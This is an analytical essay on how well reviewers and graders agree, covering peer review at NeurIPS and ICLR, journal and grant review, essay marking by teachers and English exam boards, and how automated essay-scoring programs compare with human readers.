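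There is less sign of this at NeurIPS. Cortes and Lawrence probably fitted the model to scores from before the main discussion, because the write-up of the calibration they cite is dated 2 August 2014, two days before authors could start replying to reviews. In 2021 the correlation between committees rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. Reviewers at this conference don't change their scores much. In *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) found that only 1,193 of 12,154 scored reviews changed after the authors replied, and that the average score moved by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

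The choice of reviewers is another possibility. If an area chair favours people from one school of thought, the reviewers of one copy will resemble each other more than they resemble the other copy's reviewers. That could have happened in 2014, when each copy had its own area chair and drew on its own half of the reviewers. In 2021, the organisers assigned a single group of reviewers to each paper and then split the group at random, so the 0.31 from that year should be mostly free of this problem.

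Differences in reviewers' harshness that remained after calibration can't explain the gap by themselves. Even if calibration had removed none of these differences, the model would still predict a correlation of 0.72 between the committees' averages.

This doesn't establish why the 2014 reviewers of the same copy of a paper agreed so well. But the comparison between committees deserves more weight than the comparison within them, because reviewers on different committees had no contact with each other.

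### Pairs of reviewers at ICLR

ICLR's reviews are public, so anyone can correlate two reviewers' scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 across 112,180 pairs of human reviews from ICLR 2026, using scores from before the authors replied. Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, report a correlation of 0.41 between two human reviewers at ICLR 2025.

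Some of that difference may arise because ICLR reviewers often revise their scores during discussion, and Jiang and Ng don't say whether they used the first or final scores. They also correlated ranks instead of raw scores, and they sampled only 300 papers, so their figure is less precise.

With a single-judge reliability of 0.18, averages of four ICLR reviews would correlate at 0.47, well below the 0.575 at NeurIPS in 2021. The two conferences have different submissions and scoring scales, so this gap is not good evidence of a decline. The estimate of 0.3 for NeurIPS falls between the two ICLR figures.

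Raw agreement rates are harder to interpret. In *FARS* (2026), volunteers reviewed papers by an automated research system. Among the 95 papers with at least two reviews, reviewers gave identical ratings to 28.4% and ratings one level apart to another 47.4%. Chance alone could account for much of this agreement if most papers received one of the two middle ratings, so these figures don't necessarily show stronger agreement than a correlation of 0.18.

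### Co-authors disagree too

A natural explanation for all this disagreement is that reviewers don't know the papers well enough. The authors do, and they disagree as well.

Before the NeurIPS 2021 reviews came out, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked everyone with more than one submission to rank their own papers by scientific contribution, without discussing their answers with each other (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022). In 1,357 cases, two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers. When neither declared a tie, they put the papers in opposite orders 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

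The correlation between reviewers' scores can be converted into a rate of reversals, for comparison with the co-authors' 32%. If opinions follow a bell curve, two judges whose scores correlate at *r* will put a random pair of papers in opposite orders with probability arccos(*r*) / π. For reviewers who correlate at 0.3, that is 40%. The co-authors' 32% corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. By this rough conversion, co-authors agree more than reviewers do, but are still far from full agreement.

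The comparison isn't entirely fair to either group. Two papers from the same team may be closer in quality than two random submissions, which makes them harder to rank. Leaving out ties makes ranking easier, because it removes some of the hardest pairs. Co-authors also have reasons to disagree that reviewers lack, such as preferring the paper they did most of the work on. Also, only 35.5% of the possible rankings were submitted.

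Authors disagreed with the conference about as often as with each other. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. Knowing a paper well didn't help authors predict whether it would be accepted, either. The median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only 25.8% that year. Among papers given more than a 35% chance, those with higher predictions were no more likely to be accepted.

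Rastogi and colleagues conclude that ranking papers objectively may be very hard or even impossible, and they question models of peer review that assume each paper has a "true quality". This objection does not rule out the calibration model if the model's first term means only the quality that reviewers agree on. Disagreement between co-authors is a more serious problem for Weijie Su's proposal to adjust review scores to fit the author's own ranking of their papers. If co-authors disagree a third of the time, the conference would have to decide which author to believe.

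### Journals

The inconsistency of NeurIPS reviews is normal by the standards of scientific journals. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 reliability coefficients from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34. Studies that reported kappa instead had an average of 0.17.

The 0.34 comes from a method that allows reliability to differ from one study to the next. A second method, which assumes that all studies share one underlying value and so gives much more weight to large studies, produced 0.23. The second figure is lower because large studies found less agreement. The expected reliability was 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tend to be published only if they find high agreement, which would mean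 that 0.34 is too high.

Bornmann and colleagues found that agreement between reviewers did not detectably depend on the discipline, the decade, or whether reviewers knew the authors' names. The last result is weak, since only three of the 44 coefficients in that analysis came from journals known to hide authors' and reviewers' names from each other. The lack of a difference between disciplines is more interesting, because many people expect natural scientists to agree more than social scientists. They side with the sociologist Stephen Cole, who argued that every field lacks consensus about its newest work.

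Some disagreement between reviewers is useful. An editor who sends a paper to one specialist and one generalist is asking for two different opinions, and will probably get them. John Bailar, quoted by Bornmann and colleagues, thought that too much agreement meant the editor had chosen redundant reviewers. None of these coefficients measures how much of the disagreement is useful in this way.

### Grants

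Grant reviewers agree about as poorly. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7.

| Funder | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Average distance from the application's mean score | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Society | 1.11 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
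| Kavli Trust | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Research Council | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Reviewers for the Foundation Dam disagreed by the fewest points but had the lowest reliability, because their scores covered such a narrow range that even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. The Kavli Trust had only twelve reviewers, who disagreed by nearly twice as much, but their scores were also more spread out and reliability was higher.

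Reviewers disagree mostly about particular applications, and differences in how harsh or lenient they are overall explain little of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that correcting every score for the reviewer's usual level would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. In the 2014 NeurIPS model, the offset for each reviewer's harshness or leniency was also the smallest of the three parts.

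Reviewers whom the funders had picked for their specialist knowledge disagreed more than panel members did, by about 15% of the average disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to disagree less. Specialists may notice more things to disagree about, or funders may send them the most difficult applications.

Other funders' figures are similar. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (2012), Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel studied 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Hesselberg and colleagues put the reliability of one review there at 0.26. In *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (2017), Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding list reliabilities of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 for other sciences, and 0.23 for medical research.

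Domenic Cicchetti's 1991 review is an early source on reviewer reliability at the US National Science Foundation. Hesselberg and colleagues cite it for single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* gives 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes, but describes these as reliabilities of averaged ratings. The figures are more likely to be for single reviewers, because if averages of several reviews had agreed that poorly, single reviewers would have been far less reliable than those in Norway or Austria.

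Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), however, in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for these European Union research grants, even before they met. Pina and colleagues think the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. That would make the result less impressive, because experts who give nearly every proposal a high score will give similar scores even if they disagree about which proposals are better.

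### The NIH studies

The lowest figures for agreement come from two experiments on NIH applications. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a recreation of the NIH process. They found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written critiques, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

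In a larger study, *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists each review three of 48 proposals, so that every proposal received about 26 reviews. They estimated that the average overall score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Both estimates imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer, the same as the alpha that Carnes and Pier report for individual reviewers.

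NIH reviewers may still be able to recognise a bad application, because both experiments used only proposals that NIH eventually funded. Some had succeeded at the first attempt, and for the others Forscher's reviewers saw the original version that NIH had turned down. The range of quality was therefore narrow, which lowers reliability. The title of a university news article by Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, describes the result more accurately than "no agreement" does.

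Hamilton quotes one of the investigators as saying they were most surprised that individual reviewers were internally consistent, but different reviewers converted the number of weaknesses they found into a score differently. Two people could find the same weaknesses in an application and still score it differently. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that something similar happens when reviewers weight originality and clarity differently.

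Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked to rate. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed least about an application's significance, and that it would take 17 to 21 of them to rate it with a reliability of 0.5. They agreed most about the investigator's track record, and the researchers suspect this is because reviewers simply counted publications and earlier grants.

NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 had similar difficulty judging importance. Besides giving a main score, they marked whether each paper might have a major impact. Cortes and Lawrence found that the two committees' average answers to this question correlated at only 0.27, about half the figure for the main score. With three reviewers' answers in each average, that implies a correlation of about 0.11 between individual reviewers.

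## How closely do two people agree on the grade of an essay?

Two people who grade an essay by their own standards agree about as poorly as two reviewers of a conference paper. In the best-known study, their grades correlated at 0.31. Trained readers who share a scoring guide agree much more closely, with an average quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.75 in one large collection of American school tests. The two figures are roughly comparable, because quadratic weighted kappa equals the correlation when both readers' scores have the same average and spread.

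### Grading without a guide

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott, of the University of Wisconsin, sent copies of two English examination papers to high schools and asked teachers to mark them out of 100. More than a hundred teachers did. Marks ranged from the 60s to the high 90s for one paper and from 50 to the high 90s for the other.

The gap between the highest and lowest marks exaggerates the disagreement, because it grows with the number of teachers. When about 140 marks follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest are usually a little over five standard deviations apart. A gap of nearly 50 points therefore suggests a standard deviation of about nine. Two teachers picked at random would then differ by about ten points on average, which is still enough to change a letter grade.

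Marks varied widely in mathematics too. When Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise a year later with a geometry paper, the marks ranged from below 30 to above 90. Some teachers took off points only for wrong answers, while others also took them off for untidiness or bad spelling.

Researchers can tell a harsh grader from one who disliked a particular paper only if each person grades many papers. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers sort 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers gave them no common instructions about what to reward, because they wanted to see what opinions people held when nobody controlled the grading.

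The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, across all 1,378 pairs of the 53 readers. Differences in harshness don't lower a correlation, and the students varied widely in ability, so the papers weren't too similar to tell apart. The wide range of ability makes this result worse than the similar figures for conference and grant reviewers, who often have to choose between submissions of much the same standard.

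The study's more famous result is that every paper received at least five different grades out of a possible nine, and 94% received at least seven. This mostly follows from the correlation. If 53 readers correlate at 0.31 and use the nine grades in a bell-shaped pattern, an average paper should receive about eight different grades. Even if they correlated at 0.70, it would receive about six.

Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together more than general agreement would explain. They found a substantial core of agreement on the merit of the papers, and also five "schools of thought" among the readers. They worked out what each school valued from the comments that readers had written on the papers. One school cared most about ideas, one about organisation, one about wording, one about style and personality, and one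 about mechanics such as spelling and punctuation.

A much less conclusive earlier study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), also found a large general factor. It had only 20 readers and 38 essays, and Torgerson and Green warned that their three weak groups might be due to chance.

A school of thought is a taste that some readers share and others don't, so it doesn't fit neatly into either part of a score, shared quality or individual taste. It also makes agreement depend on which readers are paired. Two readers who both care about ideas may agree quite well, and conclude that grading essays is easier than it is.

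The schools of thought didn't simply follow the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. Perhaps the English teachers' grades were closer to the judgment all the readers shared, or perhaps the English teachers were more consistent, which would raise their correlation with everybody.

More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or from preferences peculiar to one reader. The study can't separate the two, because each reader graded each paper only once.

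### How testing organisations raised agreement

Attempts to control grading are older than the 1961 study. One early method gave teachers a ranked set of sample compositions whose merit other people had already judged. A teacher could compare a new composition with the samples and give it the value of the closest match. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this method in *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale* (1913). For one set, 160 members of an English teachers' conference in Illinois judged samples by writers ranging from high-school pupils to Hawthorne and Thackeray.

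By the early 1920s, an examination board whose results American colleges accepted was also controlling how its readers graded. According to a correspondent in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor*, the readers all got the same instructions and worked together for several days "under the eyes of vigilant chiefs". The board had a second person read any paper close to the pass mark, where a small error matters most.

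Modern testing organisations use more elaborate versions of the same controls. A scoring guide, which examiners in England call a mark scheme, sets out what earns marks. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, distinguishes three designs. An objective scheme gives the single right answer, and the marker only checks for a match. A points-based scheme lists what deserves credit, and the marker looks for it. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of work, and the marker chooses the description that fits best, then an exact mark within that level.

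Essays usually need a levels-based mark scheme, the kind that leaves the most room for disagreement. Some of these schemes are analytic, with separate descriptions for qualities such as organisation and accuracy, and others are holistic, with one description of the whole piece at each level. An analytic scheme with fixed weights directly addresses the differences between Diederich's schools, because it stops one reader from giving most weight to ideas while another gives most weight to spelling.

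A scoring guide leaves words like "clear" and "well developed" open to interpretation, and sample essays at each score fix their meaning. If all readers have seen an essay that earned a 4 and know why, a lenient reader is less likely to give ordinary work a 4. Samples therefore mainly limit how lenient or harsh readers are and how widely they spread their scores.

In training, readers practise on essays that senior readers have already scored, and discuss any differences. Organisations may also turn away people who can't match the senior readers' scores. Both measures raise agreement, because readers either adopt the official standard or don't get to score. The agreement among the remaining readers therefore partly reflects what the organisation has taught them.

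Training alone can fail to make teachers' grades agree. In *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, Brimi (2011) repeated the 1912 study with ninety teachers from one school district who had spent nearly 20 hours learning to assess writing by separate traits, such as organisation and word choice. The 73 who returned a mark gave the same paper anything from 50 to 96. Teachers who know which traits to look for can still disagree about how many points out of 100 to deduct for a weak one.

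Exam boards in England keep checking examiners after training. Senior examiners mark some answers in advance, and the boards mix these "seeds" into an examiner's ordinary work. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers, and examiners don't know which ones they are. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the senior examiners' marks may get guidance or retraining, or may have to stop marking.

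Averaging two readers' scores makes a grade more reliable, even if neither reader changes their mind. If single readers' scores correlate at 0.31, the average of two has a reliability of 0.47. American testing programmes often bring in a third reader when the first two are more than a point apart. A second reading only works if the second reader can't see the first score. The useful agreement rate is the one measured before anyone settles the differences.

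Second readings are expensive, and most exam answers in England are marked only once. Exam boards get some of the same benefit by dividing each script among examiners. According to *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), an examiner typically marks many students' answers to one question. A student who gets a harsh examiner for one essay may get a generous one for the next.

### Agreement in large tests

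The Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition to build essay-scoring programs, released thousands of essays that American students in grades 7 to 10 had written in response to eight prompts. Two human readers scored each essay. The quadratic weighted kappa between the two readers averaged about 0.75. It ranged from a little over 0.6, for a prompt that asked for a long personal story about laughter, to about 0.85, for one that asked for a short response to a reading passage and was scored from 0 to 3.

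It is doubtful that all of this counts as essay grading. Les Perelman points out in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis & Ben Hamner* that half of the samples were one-paragraph responses about literature or reading comprehension. The readers' kappas average a little under 0.8 on the four prompts of that kind and a little over 0.7 on the four that asked for proper essays. Perelman's main objection is that the study of the competition never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure, which is a problem for the human scores as well as for the programs.

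Two readers can reach a kappa of 0.75 without usually giving the same score, because quadratic weighting penalises near misses lightly. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2018) collected figures from several countries, mostly for answers marked on scales of about six marks. Two markings matched exactly 46% to 75% of the time and were within one mark of each other 87% to 98% of the time. On the Test of Written English, an American test for non-native English speakers, readers matched a definitive score on 65% to 75% of essays.

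Agreement within one point is less impressive than it sounds, because two readers would often score that closely by chance. Suppose readers use a six-point scale and give the scores, from lowest to highest, to 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% of essays. Two readers who assigned scores at random in those proportions, without reading the essays, would match exactly 23% of the time and come within one point 62% of the time.

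### The probability of the definitive grade

The most detailed evidence on school exams comes from Ofqual, which regulates exams in England. Rhead and colleagues at Ofqual used the seeds to estimate how often a student gets the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have produced. They drew on 16.4 million marking decisions, nearly all from the summer 2017 exams, for GCSEs (usually taken at 16) and AS and A levels (usually taken at 17 and 18).

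The senior examiners' mark for a seed is its definitive mark. For every question, the researchers calculated the average difference between examiners' marks and the definitive mark, and how much the differences varied. They added these up across the questions to estimate how far a student's total might be from its definitive total. They then calculated the chance that a difference of that size would change the student's grade, and averaged the result over the marks that students got.

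Suppose that a grade covers 10 marks, and that examiners' totals vary around the definitive total with a standard deviation of 4. A student in the middle of the grade has a 79% chance of getting it, and one right on a boundary has about an even chance. The average across the grade is about 68%. It would rise to 84% if examiners halved their errors, or if the exam spread students out enough that each grade covered 20 marks.

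The measure therefore depends on the design of the exam as well as on the examiners, and two subjects could differ partly because their grades differ in width. The table gives results for single exam papers. Rhead and colleagues list a threshold 0.05 below the mean for each subject, so the means here are those thresholds plus 0.05.

| Subject | Papers | Average probability of the definitive grade | A quarter of papers fall below |
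|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Physics | 45 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Biology | 39 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Geography | 31 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| English language | 19 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| English literature | 27 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| History | 64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| English language and literature | 11 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Most qualifications combine several papers, and the final grade is more reliable than the grade on any one of them. With three similar papers, each grade covers three times as many marks, but the typical error is only 1.7 times as large, because harsh and generous marking partly cancel out. In the invented example, the probability would rise from 68% to 82%.

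For whole qualifications, the probability of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. Mathematics papers mostly consist of short questions with one right answer, while English examiners have to judge extended writing. But the probability of getting either the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95 for every qualification, including English.

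The press had already reported the single-paper figures from the 2016 edition as the share of "correct" grades. Dickens, in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds*, wrote that nearly half of English literature pupils did not get the correct grade on a particular paper. "Correct" is too strong a word for an essay grade. Two experienced examiners can defend different marks for the same essay, but the data contain only the mark that senior examiners chose. Counting every defensible mark would have raised the probabilities. Williamson suggests keeping "accuracy" for questions with objectively right answers, and using "agreement" when the standard is a senior examiner's judgment.

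Comparison with a senior examiner may also overstate how well two ordinary examiners would agree. In the invented example, if the definitive mark contains no error, two separate markings would produce the same grade only about 57% of the time, because they can err in opposite directions. By the same rough calculation, the 0.52 for English language and literature would fall to about 0.40. If the definitive mark is as variable as anyone else's, 0.52 is the right figure for two ordinary markings. The true figure is probably between 0.40 and 0.52.

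The seeds could make marking look more reliable than it is if senior examiners mostly picked answers that are easy to mark, or if examiners remembered seeds they had seen before. Unusually difficult seeds would have the opposite effect. The researchers also assumed that computers mark multiple-choice answers perfectly, which is reasonable but improves the results of some subjects more than others. The metrics cover only the marking. Even if examiners agreed perfectly, a student's grade could still depend on luck, because the student might have written a better or worse essay on a different question.

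### What has changed since 2018

Rhead and colleagues found that marking consistency on six-mark questions was stable from 2013 to 2017. Their qualification-level figures appear to be the latest full set, so it is hard to tell whether marking has improved since then. When Ofqual answered a parliamentary question in 2025, it still cited its published metrics as evidence that marking was generally good and comparable with other countries' systems.

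Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, reports that exam boards changed 38.8% of the marks they reviewed when students challenged their summer 2025 results. Students challenged 4.6% of grades, and 24.1% of those challenges led to a new grade, so about 1.1% of all grades changed.

Neither 38.8% nor 1.1% is a good estimate of how often grades are wrong. Schools and students tend to challenge results that look odd or fall just short of a boundary, so 38.8% is too high for grades overall. The 1.1% is too low because it treats every unchallenged grade as right. Reviewers also change a mark only if they find a marking error. An examiner who would have given the essay two more marks, but can see how a colleague reached the original one, should leave it unchanged. The figures on challenges would therefore miss much of the disagreement that the seeds pick up.

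Sherwood, a long-standing critic of English exam grades, asks how many errors remain among the 97.1% of marks that nobody reviewed, and has called on Ofqual to publish the consistency metrics routinely. Those metrics would give a much better estimate of the remaining errors than the challenges can.

### Does a scoring guide buy agreement by narrowing quality?

Critics of scoring guides argue that the guides raise agreement by leaving out the things people disagree about. This is plainly true in the extreme case of tests for young children that count the words written, the words spelled correctly and the correct word sequences, which Mroczkowski (2026) describes in *Approaches and considerations for the assessment of writing*. Markers can score these tests very reliably, and the scores do separate younger pupils from older ones, but having many correctly spelled words doesn't make a child's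 story good.

Less extreme guides have a milder form of the problem. Markers using the Writing Assessment Measure, developed for children in England and Wales, score ideas, vocabulary, sentence structure and technical accuracy separately. They were least consistent in scoring the development of ideas. A test developer could increase agreement by giving ideas less weight, although many readers would consider them the most important part of the writing.

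Mroczkowski also describes a study in which markers scored stories by 115 American children for authorial voice, the personal style that gives a reader a sense of the writer. Markers tended to associate academic ability with good grammar, spelling and punctuation, and gave some children little credit for individuality. The researchers blamed standardised tests for pushing teachers to focus on conventions rather than expression. The result fits what the critics would predict, but a study of 115 stories can't establish that tests caused it.

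Replacing detailed criteria with a single overall impression doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, describes the objection that holistic readers work hastily and let their first impressions decide the score. Readers who all react to a neat opening paragraph will agree with each other, but they too are grading on a narrow criterion, and nobody has written it down.

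The best reply to the critics is that a narrower target can be stated and taught. A student whose essay went to one of Diederich's 53 readers could not know whether that reader cared about ideas or punctuation. With a published guide, the student can find out what counts, a teacher can teach it, and both can complain if an examiner ignores it. This matters especially for exams like GCSEs, which are supposed to reward students for learning a particular course.

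A guide can also include qualities that are hard to score. Mroczkowski cites the literature course in Western Australia, where marking keys list weighted criteria for creative writing. Diederich's 1966 rating scale had separate scores for ideas, organisation, wording, "flavor", spelling and punctuation, and it counted ideas and organisation double. Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, argues that Diederich's less familiar papers call for a new reading of the 1961 study. The study's stated purpose was to reveal common causes of disagreement, though it is easy to use as an argument for making readers think alike. The 1966 scale kept a place for each of the five schools.

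How much useful judgment a scoring guide discards therefore depends on the kind of disagreement it removes. Nothing of value is lost if it stops a tired reader from giving a careless 3, or gets two people to use the number 4 in the same way. But if it requires a reader who loves original writing to ignore originality, the scores become more consistent and contain less of what that reader knew. The agreement rate rises in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

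The reply justifies using guides in exams, but 0.75 only measures how closely the ASAP readers agreed on how well an essay met a standard they had been given. For two educated people judging good writing without such a standard, the 0.31 from 1961 is still the better guess.

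## What does it show when a program agrees with graders as well as they agree with each other?

It shows that, on essays like the ones in the test, the program predicts the readers' shared opinion about as well as one more reader would. This is easier than it sounds, because a single reader's score reflects a lot of individual taste and random variation from one occasion to the next. A program can therefore match or beat a second reader without doing anything that resembles reading.

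### From counting words to language models

In 1966 the educational psychologist Ellis Page described Project Essay Grade, the first essay-scoring program. Computers then couldn't assess an argument, so Page had the program measure things that tend to go with good writing, such as the number of words, sentence length and punctuation. He then used regression to find the weights that best reproduced human readers' scores. According to *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020), Page used 32 features and 276 essays by high-school students, and the program's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with human scores.

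Later programs kept this approach but used better features. ETS, which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, built one called e-rater. According to ETS, its features include vocabulary complexity, the proportion of grammatical errors, scores for organisation and development, and idiomatic phrasing. Its developers can fit the weights to a single essay question or use one general set for many questions. Researchers later trained neural networks such as BERT on scored essays, so nobody had to choose the features by hand.

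All of these programs learn from human scores, but a teacher can also give a modern language model a scoring guide and an essay and ask for a mark, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. A program trained on readers' scores is built to agree with readers. A language model given only the scoring guide may mark in quite different ways from the readers, so its agreement with them is less predictable.

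### Why a program can beat a second reader

Suppose that readers differ in no systematic way in how harsh they are. Each score is then the essay's shared quality, *T*, plus a remainder of taste and occasion noise. Two readers' scores have only *T* in common, so their correlation is the single-judge reliability, *r*:

variance of *T* / variance of scores = *r*

Now replace one reader with a program that reports *T* exactly. It still varies together with the other reader only through *T*, but its own scores contain no remainder and are less spread out. The correlation becomes

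variance of *T* / (standard deviation of *T* × standard deviation of scores) = √*r*

If two readers' scores correlate at 0.50, a perfect predictor of the quality they both perceive would correlate with either reader's scores at 0.71. Its correlation is higher because it adds no noise of its own to the reader's, whereas the correlation between the two readers is lowered by noise in both sets of scores.

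An imperfect program can agree with a reader more closely than a second reader does. If its scores correlate with *T* at *p*, they correlate with one reader's scores at *p* × √*r*. This is higher than *r*, the correlation between two readers, whenever *p* is above √*r*, the correlation between a single reader's scores and *T*.

Suppose that word count correlates at 0.80 with shared quality in a set of essays. If two readers correlate with each other at 0.50, a program that only counts words would correlate with a reader at 0.57. The program would predict a reader's scores better than another reader would, but nobody would say it was a better judge of writing than people are. The average of just two readers would correlate with shared quality at 0.82, slightly above the program's 0.80.

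Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested this with simulated data, in which the true scores are known. They simulated 10,000 responses, 200 readers and 25 programs. When readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.65, a nearly perfect program's scores correlated with a reader's at 0.80, as the formula predicts. A "medium" program's scores correlated at 0.86 with the true scores and at 0.69 with a reader's, so even this program agreed with a reader more closely than a second reader did.

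Real programs can get close to the limit on simple tasks. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports on a test question that asked schoolchildren learning English to describe a picture for 0, 1 or 2 points. Two readers' scores correlated at 0.82, and the program's scores had an estimated correlation of 0.99 with the readers' shared opinion. That implies a correlation of about 0.90 with a single reader, almost exactly the square root of 0.82.

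The derivation assumes that readers' remainders are unrelated to each other and to the program's mistakes. It also treats all readers as equally reliable. These assumptions can fail in ways that matter:

- If readers all overrate long essays, the preference for length becomes part of *T*, and the program gets credit for copying it.
- If the program learns from one reader and is then compared with the same reader, it can pick up that person's individual taste. The limit is then the square root of repeatability instead of √*r*. For the invented judges in the first section, whose repeatability was 0.78 and single-judge reliability 0.44, the limit would rise from 0.66 to 0.88.
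- If the two readers belong to different schools of thought, like those in Diederich's study, a program that resembles one school will agree much better with one reader than with the other.

### The 2012 contest

The best-known claim that programs had caught up with readers came from the ASAP competition. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine companies' programs with the human readers whose agreement the previous section described. They had 22,029 essays in eight sets and held back 4,343 to test the programs. The University of Akron, where Shermis was a dean, announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy" for the programs and the readers.

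The table shows quadratic weighted kappas from the study, as Perelman reproduces them. Set 2 appears twice because its readers gave one score for content and style and another for the conventions of grammar and spelling.

| Essay set | Two readers | Median program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 2, content and style | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2, conventions | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
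| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The averages are 0.75 for the readers and 0.74 for the median program, but Perelman points out that the two averages measure different things. The study compared the readers with each other, and compared the programs with the essay's final score.

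In sets 1, 7 and 8, the final score combined both readers' scores, which made it less noisy and so easier to predict. In set 1, where the two readers agreed at 0.73, a perfect predictor would correlate at about 0.85 with one reader and 0.92 with the two combined. In sets 3 to 6, the final score was usually the higher of the two readers' scores. Perelman compares a program in this position to a job applicant who knows their work will be checked against the more generous of two colleagues, and so rounds up when unsure.

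Only set 2 allows a fair comparison, because the first reader's score was the final score, so the second reader and the programs were measured against the same person. The second reader beat all nine programs on both scores, and the gap is clearer after correcting for the first reader's noise. The median program's scores correlated with the first reader's at 0.71 for content and style and 0.67 for conventions, which implies correlations of about 0.79 and 0.77 with shared quality. The figures for a single human reader would be 0.89 and 0.87.

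Perelman also cites exact agreement, on which the readers did much better than the programs. In set 1, for example, two readers gave the same score 64% of the time, while the median program matched the final score 44% of the time. But this comparison is unfair to the programs. The readers used a scale from 1 to 6, while the programs had to predict a combined score from 2 to 12, where exact matches are harder.

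The study also had no tests of statistical significance. According to Perelman, Shermis later told a journalist that the companies had made leaving them out a condition of taking part. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, AEU NT's critique of plans to automate Australia's national writing test, cites a detailed reanalysis by Bennett and Zhang as refuting the claim that programs matched human readers. Bennett worked at ETS, which had entered a program in the contest, so the criticism didn't come only from opponents of the technology.

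One set of essays can't show that readers were better in general, and Perelman describes the evidence as inconclusive. The 2012 programs are also long out of date. But ETS has made a similar claim for e-rater, citing 2010 research in which it agreed with a human reader on two TOEFL and GRE essay tasks more than two readers agreed with each other. The square-root result shows why that could be true without e-rater understanding the essays better than a reader does.

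### How close is close enough?

Testing organisations need a rule for deciding when a program is good enough to use. The most influential one comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. It has three numerical requirements:

- The quadratic weighted kappa or correlation between the program and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the figure for two human readers. Researchers call this gap "degradation".
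- The program's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

The standard is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the program accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. How hard that standard is for a program to meet depends on the readers.

| Correlation between two readers | Highest possible correlation between a program and one reader | Correlation with shared quality a program needs to reach 0.70 |
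|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.56 | impossible |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

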